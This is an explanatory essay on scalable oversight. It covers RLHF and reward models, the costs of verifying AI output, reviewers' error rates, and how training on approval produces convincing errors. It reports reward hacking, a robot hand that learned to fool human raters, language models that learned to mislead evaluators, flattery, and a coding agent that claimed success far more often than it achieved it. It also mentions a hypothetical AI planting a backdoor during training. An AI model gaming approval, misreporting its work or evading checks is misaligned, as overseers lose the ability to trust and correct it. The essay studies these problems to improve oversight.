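# Scalable oversight: the cost of supervising AI systems that outperform people, and the pull of easily measured goals

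## How AI systems learn from human judgement, and where supervision fails

Scalable oversight is the problem of accurately supervising an AI system whose work is too long, too difficult or too plentiful for people to check unaided. The problem arises because developers train language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT, partly by having an overseer judge how good their writing is. The overseer may be a person, a weaker AI model or a person helped by one. When the overseer judges badly, the training reinforces the wrong behaviour.

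Developers first train a language model on a vast quantity of writing to predict what comes next. The resulting model can continue a passage without being much use as an assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a strong model at this stage. Asked to continue "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it produced George W. Bush's name and then drifted through the governor of Florida, an executive order and an international convention on plant varieties. Developers turn such a model into an assistant by further training, which Lambert divides into imitation of example answers, training on human preferences, and training on results that a program can check. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the main method for the preference stage. Nobody can write down a precise formula for what people want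 from an answer, so developers use preference data as what Lambert calls "the proxy signal".

### From comparisons to a reward model

Suppose a firm wants a model that summarises long contracts for managers who will not read them. One supply contract for machine parts is ninety pages long, and a clause on page seventy lets the supplier raise its prices after the first year. The firm has no formula for scoring a summary, but it can show people two summaries and ask which is better.

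That is roughly what Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues did in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), with Reddit posts in place of contracts. They started from a model that had learned to imitate human-written summaries. Hired labellers then read a post with a pair of candidate summaries and picked the better one, and the project gathered 64,832 such comparisons. Next the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, which reads a post and a summary and outputs a single number, r. The gap between two numbers gives a predicted chance that a labeller will choose one summary over the other:

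P(labeller prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the two scores are equal, the predicted chance that labellers will choose A is 50 per cent, and if A's score is higher by 2, the chance is about 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the labellers' actual choices as closely as possible. Chess players' Elo ratings work the same way, as Christiano, Leike and colleagues pointed out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), which applied the method to simulated robots and Atari games.

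In the last step the summarising model writes new summaries, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring summaries more likely. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty for straying from the starting model:

reward = r(summary) − β × log(probability under the new model / probability under the starting model)

The constant β sets how heavily the model is penalised for departing from its behaviour before reinforcement learning. The penalty is needed because the reward model was trained on only a narrow range of summaries, so its scores are unreliable for text unlike anything the labellers judged.

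Labellers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to human-written ones 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a model ten times its size that was trained only to imitate. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the same method to a general assistant, InstructGPT, with a team of 40 contractors. Labellers preferred the outputs of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Ouyang and colleagues cautioned that the procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and researchers, not to any broader notion of human values.

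### Three rewards

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three things that are easy to confuse: what people want from a model, what they approve when they see it, and what the training rewards.

The oracle reward is what the developer actually wants. It depends on the ground truth, which is the correct verdict on an output, as far as ample time and expertise can establish it. For the supply contract, this is the verdict two commercial lawyers would reach with as many days as they liked. They would reject any summary for the manager that describes prices as fixed.

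The human reward is the judgement developers can collect in practice, usually from one person with limited time. For example, a labeller might have ten minutes to compare two summaries of a contract. Summary A mentions the price clause, but in a dense paragraph near the end. Summary B is clear and well ordered, and states that prices are fixed for the whole term. The labeller skims the contract, does not reach the price clause on page seventy, and picks B.

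The proxy reward is the number the reward model assigns. Wen and colleagues explain that it is needed because having a person evaluate every output a model produces in training would cost too much. The summarising model therefore trains only against this number, which can be wrong because the labeller may misjudge the summary or the reward model may mispredict the labeller's judgement.

The Reddit experiment by Stiennon and colleagues clearly shows that reward models can mispredict labellers' preferences. The researchers compared summaries with edited versions that were both better and shorter. People preferred the edited version 76.4 per cent of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6 per cent of the time, which suggests that the model had learned to favour length too strongly. The researchers also trained a series of summarisers to increasing degrees against an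 early reward model. Labellers judged the summaries better after light training. With more training, quality fell but the reward model's predictions of quality did not, and eventually its scores ran opposite to people's preferences.

This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates it with an office-cleaning robot. The amount of bleach the robot uses may ordinarily track how much it cleans, but a robot rewarded for using bleach could pour it down the drain. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well on its training signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure. Lambert describes even the accuracy of a reward model as "a proxy for a proxy", because it measures a model learned from data that captures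 human preferences incompletely.

### Where a program can do the judging

For some tasks, developers can do without both the labeller and the reward model. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for a version of RLHF in which a checking program replaces the reward model. The model receives a fixed reward if the program finds its answer correct, and nothing otherwise. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the kinds of task for which such a program exists: mathematics with exact answers or formal proofs, code that comes with unit tests (small programs that run the code and compare its results with the expected ones), questions whose answers are in a database, and games with a winner.

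Automatic checks remove the risk that a labeller will be swayed by a persuasive answer or that a reward model will mispredict a labeller's judgement. A solution can still pass the check without being correct, as when code passes a thin set of tests but fails on inputs nobody tested. The size of this risk depends on the check. Three unit tests leave a good deal of room for such errors, while a formal proof checker leaves very little, though people still have to make sure that the statement it verified is the one they meant.

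A score that can be computed automatically may also fail to measure what people care about. Researchers had long scored summaries with ROUGE, which counts the overlap in wording with a human-written reference. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE agreed with their labellers about 57 per cent of the time on summaries from the imitation-trained models, and about 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from the model trained with human feedback. Similarly, a program could confirm that every date and sum in a summary of the contract appears somewhere in the ninety pages, but this would not show whether the summary left out the clause that will cost the manager money. Much of the work people want from AI systems is like this, so a person still has to judge it.

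### How the meaning of scalable oversight widened

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) popularised the term "scalable oversight", listing it as one of five research problems about accidents in machine learning. The problem arises when a designer knows the correct objective, or at least has a way to evaluate it, but cannot practically do so often. In the paper's example of an office-cleaning robot, the real objective might be how happy the user would be after spending a few hours inspecting the office. Nobody can spend those hours on every training example, so the robot learns from signals that are quicker to check, such as whether the user looks pleased or whether any dirt is visible.

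Their main suggestion was to use the time-consuming evaluation sparingly. The robot would see its true reward on a small fraction of occasions and learn from those which easily obtained signals to rely on, and when. They thought this might even encourage honesty, because a robot that sweeps a mess under the rug breaks the link between the user's first reaction and the later, thorough verdict, and so would gain nothing. This argument requires the thorough verdict to be right. If the user never lifts the rug during their few hours of inspection, the link holds and the robot still gets its reward.

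*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes scalable oversight of present systems as a problem of data and human effort, but treats it as a safety problem for a sufficiently intelligent system, because people could no longer tell whether the system was acting in their interest or deceiving them. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), by Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, defines the problem as supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors "on most skills relevant to the task at hand". This includes models that have knowledge people lack and models that intentionally mislead. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) similarly refers to tasks too complex for people to understand and verify directly.

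The wider problem is hard to study because an experimenter who cannot judge the answers cannot tell whether the oversight worked. Bowman and colleagues used a design called sandwiching, which Cotra had proposed a year earlier. Researchers pick a task on which a model does better than ordinary participants but worse than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the experts mark the results only at the end. In the contract case, office staff would work with the model to produce a summary they trusted, and the two lawyers would then judge whether the staff had been right to trust it.

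### Too few verdicts, and wrong ones

The two definitions correspond to two ways supervision can fail. People may judge too few of a system's outputs, or they may judge them wrongly. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, traces the need for scalable oversight to both problems, because frequent human evaluation is costly and complex behaviour is hard to evaluate. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) finds the same two problems in systems that carry out tasks on their own, which can act faster than a person can review or outside the reviewer's expertise.

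In software, there is already a shortage of human verdicts on AI work. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before the work becomes too difficult for experts to judge. They note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report AI writing at least 75 per cent of their new code, and quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also found that leading open-source AI projects were receiving more code and fewer human review comments per line. Comments are a rough measure of attention, and a falling rate does not show how many errors got through, but people are unlikely to catch mistakes in code they do not read.

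Human evaluators reach wrong verdicts for more than one reason. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) distinguishes simple mistakes, caused by limited time, attention or care, from an inability to evaluate difficult work even with good information and extended time. It classes the mistakes as tractable and the inability as fundamental. A labeller who missed a clause because they never reached page seventy made a simple mistake, which a longer deadline would probably have prevented. A labeller who read the clause but did not understand its indexation formula would need a different remedy.

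People disagree about how often enough time and money would let reviewers judge an AI system's actions correctly. Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* that people working on the subject focus too much on actions no human could ever understand. He considers it more central that a system may take a great many actions, each of which people could understand if they spent long enough on it. A project then has to set a budget per action, which determines how subtle a fault its reviewers can find. A thousand hours of review allows ten thousand verdicts at six minutes each, or 125 at a working day each. Shlegeris thinks the first really dangerous systems may not be much smarter than people. If so, a harmful action would be unlikely to escape reviewers who spent the whole project's budget on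 it, but could easily escape reviewers who had six minutes. The argument depends on that forecast, and weakens as systems become more capable than the people checking them. It still shows that a project with a fixed budget can get more verdicts only by giving reviewers less time for each, which makes them more likely to miss faults.

A reward model largely solves one part of this trade-off, the shortage of human verdicts. Christiano and colleagues called using human feedback directly as the reward "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. When they trained a reward model on human comparisons instead, contractors gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of the system's interactions with its environment. Each comparison took three to five seconds, and each task took between half an hour and five hours of human time. Once trained, the reward model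 can score as many outputs as the developer has computing power for.

The reward model can learn labellers' mistakes because it is trained on their verdicts. Random mistakes tend to cancel out as comparisons accumulate, and Christiano and colleagues allowed for them by assuming that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time. Mistakes that labellers share do not cancel out. Suppose 70 per cent of hurried labellers prefer summary B, the one with the false statement about prices. By the formula given earlier, the reward model fits their choices best when it scores B about 0.85 higher than A, which is the natural logarithm of 0.7/0.3. Collecting ten times as many comparisons from the same sort of labeller would make the estimate of that gap more precise, but B would still score higher.

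Training then raises the odds of the model writing B rather than A. At the theoretical optimum of the penalised reward, those odds grow by a factor of e^(0.85/β), which is nearly 4,800 for a β of 0.1. Real training stops short of the optimum but moves in the same direction, so the model can end up regularly making a mistake that 30 per cent of labellers avoided.

Correcting a shared mistake requires better judgements, which cost money. Stiennon and colleagues report that in an earlier project, labellers gave high ratings to summaries that the researchers thought were fairly poor. They responded by training every labeller, answering questions in a shared chat room and monitoring agreement throughout, until labellers agreed with researchers 77 per cent of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. This took thousands of labeller hours, even though the summaries were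 of Reddit posts that anyone can read in a minute or two.

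## What it costs to check an answer that may be wrong

Stiennon and colleagues could pay for better judgments of summaries because anybody can read a Reddit post. For longer or more technical work, the price of a judgment depends on the verification cost, meaning the time, money and expertise needed to decide whether an output is right. Many researchers expect this cost to stay manageable because they think checking an answer is generally easier than producing one. Jan Leike, who co-wrote the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences and later led alignment research at OpenAI, made this argument in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). OpenAI hoped that AI systems would do much of the research on AI safety while people judged the results, and Leike thought people could keep up because "Evaluation is easier than generation".

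### Problems with answers that are easy to check

Mathematics has the clearest examples. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit primes. Recovering the primes from the product is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second, and the security of the internet depends on that difference.

NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, and P is the class it can also solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ, which would mean that some problems are much harder to solve than to check, but nobody has proved it. A standard example is 3-SAT, a logic puzzle made of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". A computer can check a proposed answer by going through the list of conditions once. But it may need 2^n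 attempts to find an answer by trying every combination for n statements, which is about a million attempts for 20 statements and more than 10^30 for 100.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that every method of solving 3-SAT needs exponential time in the worst case. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*. The refutation came with a proof in Lean, a formal proof checker, so anyone who doubted it only had to check that the formal statement matched the hypothesis. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. The result slightly weakens one of Leike's examples, SAT solving. As far as anyone knows, solving 3-SAT is still harder than checking a solution, but the difference is smaller than the hypothesis implied.

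Another easily checked answer came from Anthropic the same month. The US National Security Agency had supplied the "seed" numbers behind widely used elliptic-curve cryptography standards without explaining their origin, and some people suspected a backdoor. Anthropic announced in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) that an internal model had traced the seeds, in under half an hour, to an ordinary random number generator started from the clock. Anyone can run the generator from the same starting point and compare the numbers. Filippo Valsorda, who had offered a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result and described it in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026). The match makes a backdoor much less plausible, even to people who don't trust the model that found it.

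Leike thought the principle held well beyond mathematics. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers can compare phones they could not build. By Leike's figures for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, a paper typically takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, with four reviewers spending three hours each. Even so, separate committees made the same decision on acceptance 77 per cent of the time. But two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5 per cent of the time, and agreement does not show that either committee was right.

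In 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei predicted in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. The prediction applies best to tasks that meet five conditions: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the results closely match the quality of the solutions, and the checker can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them. Reinforcement learning works well under these conditions because it gets many accurate rewards. If Wei is right, AI will improve fastest where oversight takes the least effort, and the work that still needs human judgement will increasingly be hard to check.

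### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that the mathematical examples prove very little. NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it shows only that checking a solution is easier than producing one "among problems for which verification is easy".

Wentworth's counterexample concerns programs that halt, that is, eventually stop running. Writing one is easy, since it can just print a single word. Checking is much harder, because no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program halts. Commenters replied that a customer does not have to accept arbitrary programs. If it is unclear whether a contractor's program halts, the customer can send it back and ask for a simpler one. This works only if the customer notices the problem, and a reply defending the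 post pointed out that a deceptive contractor would look for a program that seems certain to halt but does not.

Leike had already made an exception for deliberate deception. For example, a malicious AI system could plant a backdoor in another model by secretly controlling the randomness used in training, and a reviewer who did not know the trick would miss it. Leike also doubted that checking is easier when the code might be dangerous and reviewers therefore cannot run it, since rewriting the program from scratch might then be easier than finding a flaw hidden in it.

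The commenters also disagreed about how good a check has to be. Defenders of Wentworth's position said that people find reviewing papers easier than writing them only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem. If missing a problem carried a death sentence, they argued, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Their opponents answered that nobody would feel competent to write a paper on those terms either, and that delegating work requires only a reasonable chance of catching errors. The right standard depends on the job. A shop that orders a thousand product descriptions can accept a reviewer who catches most faults, but one missed fault in a power station's control software may cause a disaster.

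Wentworth applied the argument to household goods in *My AI model delta compared to Christiano* (2024), which contrasts Wentworth's views with those of Paul Christiano, lead author on the 2017 paper. Wentworth believes that if people researched their household goods in depth, they would find that most have faults they had not noticed and would gladly have paid to avoid. A badly placed chair and screen, for instance, may hold the neck at an awkward angle, but the soreness comes later and its cause is hard to identify. Buyers do not know to look for such faults, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. Wentworth expects the same to happen when people hand safety research to AI systems, because they will not know which properties of the work to check.

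One commenter complained that Wentworth had replaced the claim that checking is easier than producing with the claim that checking is easy. A chair can have hidden faults and still be much easier to judge than to build. The commenter is right about what Leike and Christiano meant, but the point does not help an overseer with a budget. Comparing checking with producing is useful when the same people might do either. Once an AI system can write a paper for a few dollars, the choice is between 12 hours of review and no review, rather than between 12 hours of review and 1,000 hours of writing.

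### The cost of an answer key

Checking takes less work if people prepare for it. Wei gives the example of an answer key, which lets anyone mark a competition mathematics problem. A thorough set of tests does the same for code. The preparation itself takes work, though, and the key may be wrong.

*TheoPhysEval* (2026), by Chandra and colleagues, consists of 50 unpublished, research-level problems in theoretical physics, with answers supplied by experts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer on 49 of them for under $3 each on average, while a typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. Several of its answers were first marked wrong but turned out to be correct, because the model had found errors in the human solutions. Without an answer key, the most direct check would be for an expert to redo the problem, which could cost a day's pay to confirm a $3 answer.

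Faulty answer keys are common in this field. Experts re-examined six physics benchmarks for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) and found flaws in all of them, including incorrect reference solutions, ambiguous questions and grading mistakes. These flaws accounted for 63 per cent of the error cases they audited. A developer who used such a key for training would penalise some correct answers.

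*PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, warns that even when a model's number matches a correct answer key, the argument behind it may be invalid. In its tests, models with access to tools made far fewer calculation errors but about as many conceptual ones. A program can catch calculation errors, so most of the errors that remained were the kind that needs an expert to catch.

### Work that resists checking

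Suppose a city asks an AI system whether it should charge drivers to enter the centre. Staff could check the traffic figures in the answer in an afternoon, but they still wouldn't know whether the recommendation was good. That depends on how residents weigh shorter journeys against a charge that some can barely afford, and on how traffic changes over several years. In a simpler example from Wei, anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in seconds, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years.

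A report that a program has no security holes is hard to check for a different reason, because it is a claim about every input an attacker might try. A report that a hole exists is much easier to check, because the reviewer can demonstrate the attack. This made some of Wentworth's critics optimistic, since AI systems could find flaws and people could confirm them. Another commenter objected that the owner could fix one reported flaw after another without ever knowing that none remain. This kind of oversight can reduce the number of flaws without showing that the software is safe.

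*Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* observes that some parts of alignment research seem easier to evaluate than others. Researchers can run an experiment to test whether a new training method makes today's models less prone to flattery, but they can't test whether it will keep a far more capable system honest, because they have no such system. One of Wentworth's commenters listed technologies that looked promising until people had built and sold them, including zeppelins, supersonic airliners and hydrogenated vegetable oil. Some of these technologies' problems took decades to emerge.

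### The price of catching one error

The cost of checking a single output understates what a firm pays to find a mistake, because most checks find nothing and some miss the mistake in front of them. Let q be the share of outputs that are correct and c the cost of each check. Let a be the false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer approves. If the firm checks N outputs, it spends Nc. Of these outputs, N(1 − q) are wrong, and the overseer catches N(1 − q)(1 − a) of them. Dividing the spending by the number of errors caught gives:

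cost per error caught = c / ((1 − q)(1 − a))

The table applies the formula to 1,000 outputs at $10 per check. The figures are made up for illustration.

| Share correct (q) | False acceptance rate (a) | Wrong outputs | Errors caught | Errors approved | Cost per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.4 | 100 | 60 | 40 | $167 |
| 0.90 | 0.7 | 100 | 30 | 70 | $333 |
| 0.99 | 0.4 | 10 | 6 | 4 | $1,667 |

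Checking every output is worth the money only when the loss from an undetected error exceeds the figure in the last column. If the outputs are meeting notes and a mistake costs the firm $200 on average, checking is worth it only in the first row. If they are contract summaries and a mistake costs $5,000, it is worth it in all three. The true threshold is somewhat higher because fixing an error also costs money, and overseers sometimes reject correct outputs that somebody then has to redo.

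As a system becomes more reliable, the firm has less reason to check each output, and it may be sensible to stop. At 99 per cent accuracy, 1,000 unchecked outputs contain 10 errors, fewer than the 40 the overseer missed when the system was 90 per cent accurate and the firm checked everything. But people use a reliable system more often and for more important work, and at the same accuracy, 100,000 unchecked outputs contain 1,000 errors. An average loss can also hide a rare disaster, such as sabotage, that would have justified the cost of checking everything.

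The firm also has less reason to check when errors are more convincing, but in this case the harm goes up. If the false acceptance rate rises from 0.4 to 0.7, the overseer approves 70 of every 100 wrong outputs instead of 40, and catching each error costs twice as much. Training a model to win human approval may raise the false acceptance rate.

The firm may not be able to tell which of these changes has happened. Its overseers report errors at a rate of (1 − q)(1 − a), which is 6 per cent in the table's first row and 3 per cent in its second. They would also report 3 per cent if the false acceptance rate had stayed at 0.4 and the system's accuracy had risen to 95 per cent. To distinguish a better system from a more persuasive one, the firm needs a sample of outputs whose correctness it has established by slower and more expensive means.

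A supervisor cannot rely on the system's own account instead of checking the answer. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, reports on 1,750 attempts by four models at 50 coding tasks. One model submitted finished work in every trial, but an external check found it had solved the task in only 44 per cent of them.

*It Takes Two* (Zhao, Chen and Zhou, 2024) describes a similar problem in blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies, called the "Verifier's Dilemma". When a system is secure and has few or no cheaters, the participants who verify its records have too little reason to do honest checks that take effort. They then neglect the checks, which makes the system less secure. The same could happen to a firm that stopped checking a model because its recent work had been good, especially if the checks had been helping to keep it good.

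### How many errors reviewers catch

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people catch mistakes made by an AI agent that browses the web for them. The agent, Magentic-UI, shows its user a record of its steps with screenshots and summaries. The researchers ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm.

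In the first study, participants supervised the agent while it worked on several tasks at once. One task was to calculate how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets for four visits. Ten of the 12 completed answers were wrong. The agent most often went wrong by using an estimate when it failed to find the youth price. It did this six times, and only three of the participants noticed, none of whom went on to find the correct answer. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the official website but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it".

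The second study tested three ways of summarising a finished task: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to evidence, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39 per cent of the time with the flowchart, 52 per cent with the linked text and 65 per cent with the checklist. The checklist also took longest, at nearly nine minutes per task compared with six and a half for each of the others. The tasks differed between the three designs, which may explain some of the gap. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

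For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into a new interface and compared it with the ordinary one. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong. Average accuracy was 73 per cent with the ordinary interface and 77 per cent with the new one, and the average time fell from 233 seconds to 221. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers under each interface, a false acceptance rate of 46 per cent. Accuracy rose slightly because participants rejected two correct answers with the ordinary interface and none with the new one.

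When people spotted an error, they did work faster with the new interface, taking 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But participants who accepted a wrong answer were also more confident with the new interface, rating their confidence at 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. The study was too small to measure any of these effects precisely, but it gives little reason to think that a clearer display lowers the false acceptance rate.

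These results also give a rough estimate of the time needed to catch an error. With the ordinary interface and half the answers wrong, participants spent about 14 minutes for every error they caught. At the same speed and accuracy, they would have spent about 72 minutes per error if one answer in ten had been wrong, and about 12 hours if one in a hundred had been. The real figures could well be higher, because people who expect few errors probably look less carefully than volunteers in a study about finding them.

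### Sending only some outputs for review

A firm can spend less per error caught by checking only the answers most likely to be wrong. Suppose 90 per cent of a system's answers are correct, but only 60 per cent of those it marks as doubtful are. If each check costs $10 and checkers accept 40 per cent of wrong answers, catching an error costs about $42 when the firm checks only the doubtful answers, compared with $167 when it checks everything. The saving depends on the marked answers being wrong more often than the rest.

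AI systems that are about equally accurate can need quite different amounts of human review. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems on 750 audits of patient records. A typical audit asked whether a patient in intensive care had developed an acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and stated its confidence, and a policy determined which cases should go to a clinician. On their own, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8 per cent of the time and Sonnet 5 72.5 per cent. To meet a reliability target of 76 per cent, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2 per cent of cases, while Sonnet 5 needed review of 29.6 per cent, or nearly 100 fewer reviews per 1,000 cases.

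The target was also low, since a system that barely meets it gets nearly one in four cases wrong even after clinicians have reviewed a large share of them. Selective review offers little protection against errors that a system makes confidently, because the system does not send those cases to a person.

### An economic model of the gap

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. They argue that as AI systems take over more work, growth will depend less on how much the systems can produce than on how much of it people can verify. Their model gives each task two costs:

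cost to automate = H / (K × (A + P))

cost to verify = w × t / S

In the first formula, H is a measure of the task's complexity, K is computing power, A is public knowledge and P is the firm's private knowledge. In the second, w is the reviewer's wage, t is the time until the outcome shows whether the work was right, and S is the reviewer's experience. For an error that a compiler catches, t is milliseconds, and for a venture capital investment it is years. Experience lowers the cost because experts can judge an outcome without waiting for it, but they also charge more. A verdict from a reviewer with four times the experience and eight times the wage of another costs twice as much.

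Firms automate a task when that costs less than a person's wage, and they can afford to verify it when verification costs less than a given budget. Catalini and colleagues define the measurability gap as the share of tasks worth automating minus the share that people can afford to verify. They define the verifiable share as the share of tasks that are both worth automating and affordable to verify.

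The measurability gap can understate the problem. Suppose an economy has 100 tasks, of which 60 are worth automating, 50 are affordable to verify, and 30 are both. The gap is only 10 per cent, but firms could automate 30 tasks that nobody can afford to check. The verifiable share, also 30 per cent here, makes the problem easier to see.

Catalini and colleagues argue that firms may deploy systems in such tasks anyway, because the firm collects the gains while other people bear part of the losses. In the earlier example, suppose each output is worth $50 to the firm and 10 per cent of outputs are wrong. Each error costs the firm $100 and other people $400. A check costs $10 and catches 60 per cent of errors. The firm makes an average of $40 per output without checks ($50 − $10) and $36 with them ($50 − $10 − $4), so it does better by not checking. If everyone's losses are counted, an unchecked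 output is worth nothing on average ($50 − $50), while a checked one is worth $20 ($50 − $10 − $20). Catching an error costs about $167 in checks, which is more than the $100 the firm would lose from it but much less than the $500 total loss. Legal liability for the other $400 would give the firm a reason to check.

This incentive follows from ordinary economics, but the model's larger predictions depend on assumptions. Catalini and colleagues assumed the two cost formulas rather than estimating them from data. The gap widens in their model largely because they also assumed that computing power and knowledge will keep growing while human time and experience stay scarce. They point out that the first popular uses of AI were chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds. This fits the model, but it does not show whether the gap is growing, or how quickly.

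The model also treats unverified work as contributing nothing to output, which is hard to accept. A program that nobody has read may run well, and if 90 per cent of a system's unchecked answers are correct, most of them are probably useful. The budget B is another simplification. The most a firm should pay for a check is the loss it expects the check to prevent, which in the earlier notation is (1 − q)(1 − a) times the loss from an error. That amount falls when a system becomes more reliable or its errors become more convincing, so firms could stop verifying a task even if the cost of verifying it never rose.

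Catalini and colleagues think better tools for observing AI systems could lower the cost to verify. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made a small attempt at this with an interface that saved users some time but did not help them catch more errors. Having AI systems check each other could lower the cost further, but they may make the same mistakes. Catalini and colleagues also worry that expertise will become scarcer, because people learn to judge work by doing it and firms are automating the junior jobs where they used to learn. They cite a 16 per cent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. If that continues, there could eventually be fewer experienced reviewers, though employment figures do not measure expertise.

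Academic publishing already receives more work than its reviewers can comfortably handle. Researchers share papers on the preprint server arXiv before journals have reviewed them, and moderators screen the submissions. Monthly submissions roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope", according to the server's announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026). From 1 October, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, calling the limit a stopgap in response to AI. Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) that submissions rose again in October, to a then-record 42,152. Because the limit applies to each submitter, the total can still grow as more people submit papers.

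## How training for approval produces convincing errors

Training a model on overseers' approval can increase the number of wrong outputs they approve, and the cost of catching errors depends on that number. In an early example from 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots on people's comparisons of short video clips. One robot, a hand that was supposed to grasp a ball, learned to hover between the ball and the camera. On a flat screen it seemed to be holding the ball, so the people watching approved. The researchers then added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

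Training made a movement more likely whenever people preferred it, and from that camera angle, a hand in front of the ball looked much like a hand grasping it. The hand learned the misleading movement without any representation of the people watching.

### Selection without intent

The same thing can happen to a language model. Suppose a model answers managers' questions about contracts, and its answers are either correct, clumsily wrong (contradicting themselves, for example) or convincingly wrong. Overseers can't tell convincing errors from correct answers, so they approve 80 per cent of each, but they approve only 20 per cent of clumsy errors. Training then raises the odds of correct answers and convincing errors, relative to clumsy errors, by a factor that depends on how hard the developer trains. The table uses a factor of 20, and all its figures are invented.

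| Questions | Correct | Clumsily wrong | Convincingly wrong | False acceptance rate | Wrong answers approved, per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier, before training | 50% | 40% | 10% | 32% | 16 |
| Easier, after training | 81% | 3% | 16% | 70% | 14 |
| Harder, before training | 5% | 85% | 10% | 26% | 25 |
| Harder, after training | 26% | 22% | 52% | 62% | 46 |

On the easier questions, training does roughly what the developer hoped. The model gives far more correct answers, and overseers approve slightly fewer wrong ones. But the false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong answers that overseers approve, more than doubles because training removes most of the obvious errors and leaves the convincing ones.

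The model gave few correct answers to the harder questions, so training there mostly reinforced convincing errors. Approval rose from 29 to 67 per cent, with more than half of the extra approvals going to wrong answers. The model improved somewhat, but a developer who saw only the approval rate might think it had improved a great deal.

The model in this example only has to produce some convincing errors by chance, and training then makes them more common. It doesn't need to represent the overseer or detect that an answer is wrong. Training will also make any other quality that wins approval more common, including the flattery that users noticed in ChatGPT in 2025.

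### A test on human evaluators

In September 2024, Wen and colleagues published the first careful test of whether this happens with real people and ordinary training methods. Earlier experiments had mostly shown models exploiting an automatic score in ways that people could easily see, or had deliberately trained or prompted a model to mislead.

The researchers used two tasks for which they could check whether the model was right. The first used questions from QuALITY about passages of around 5,000 tokens, or several thousand words. The model had to choose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and argue for its choice. Three to five people, working without a time limit, had determined the correct answer to each question. The second task used programming problems from APPS, which have about 34 tests each on average. A program counted as correct only if it passed every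 test for its problem.

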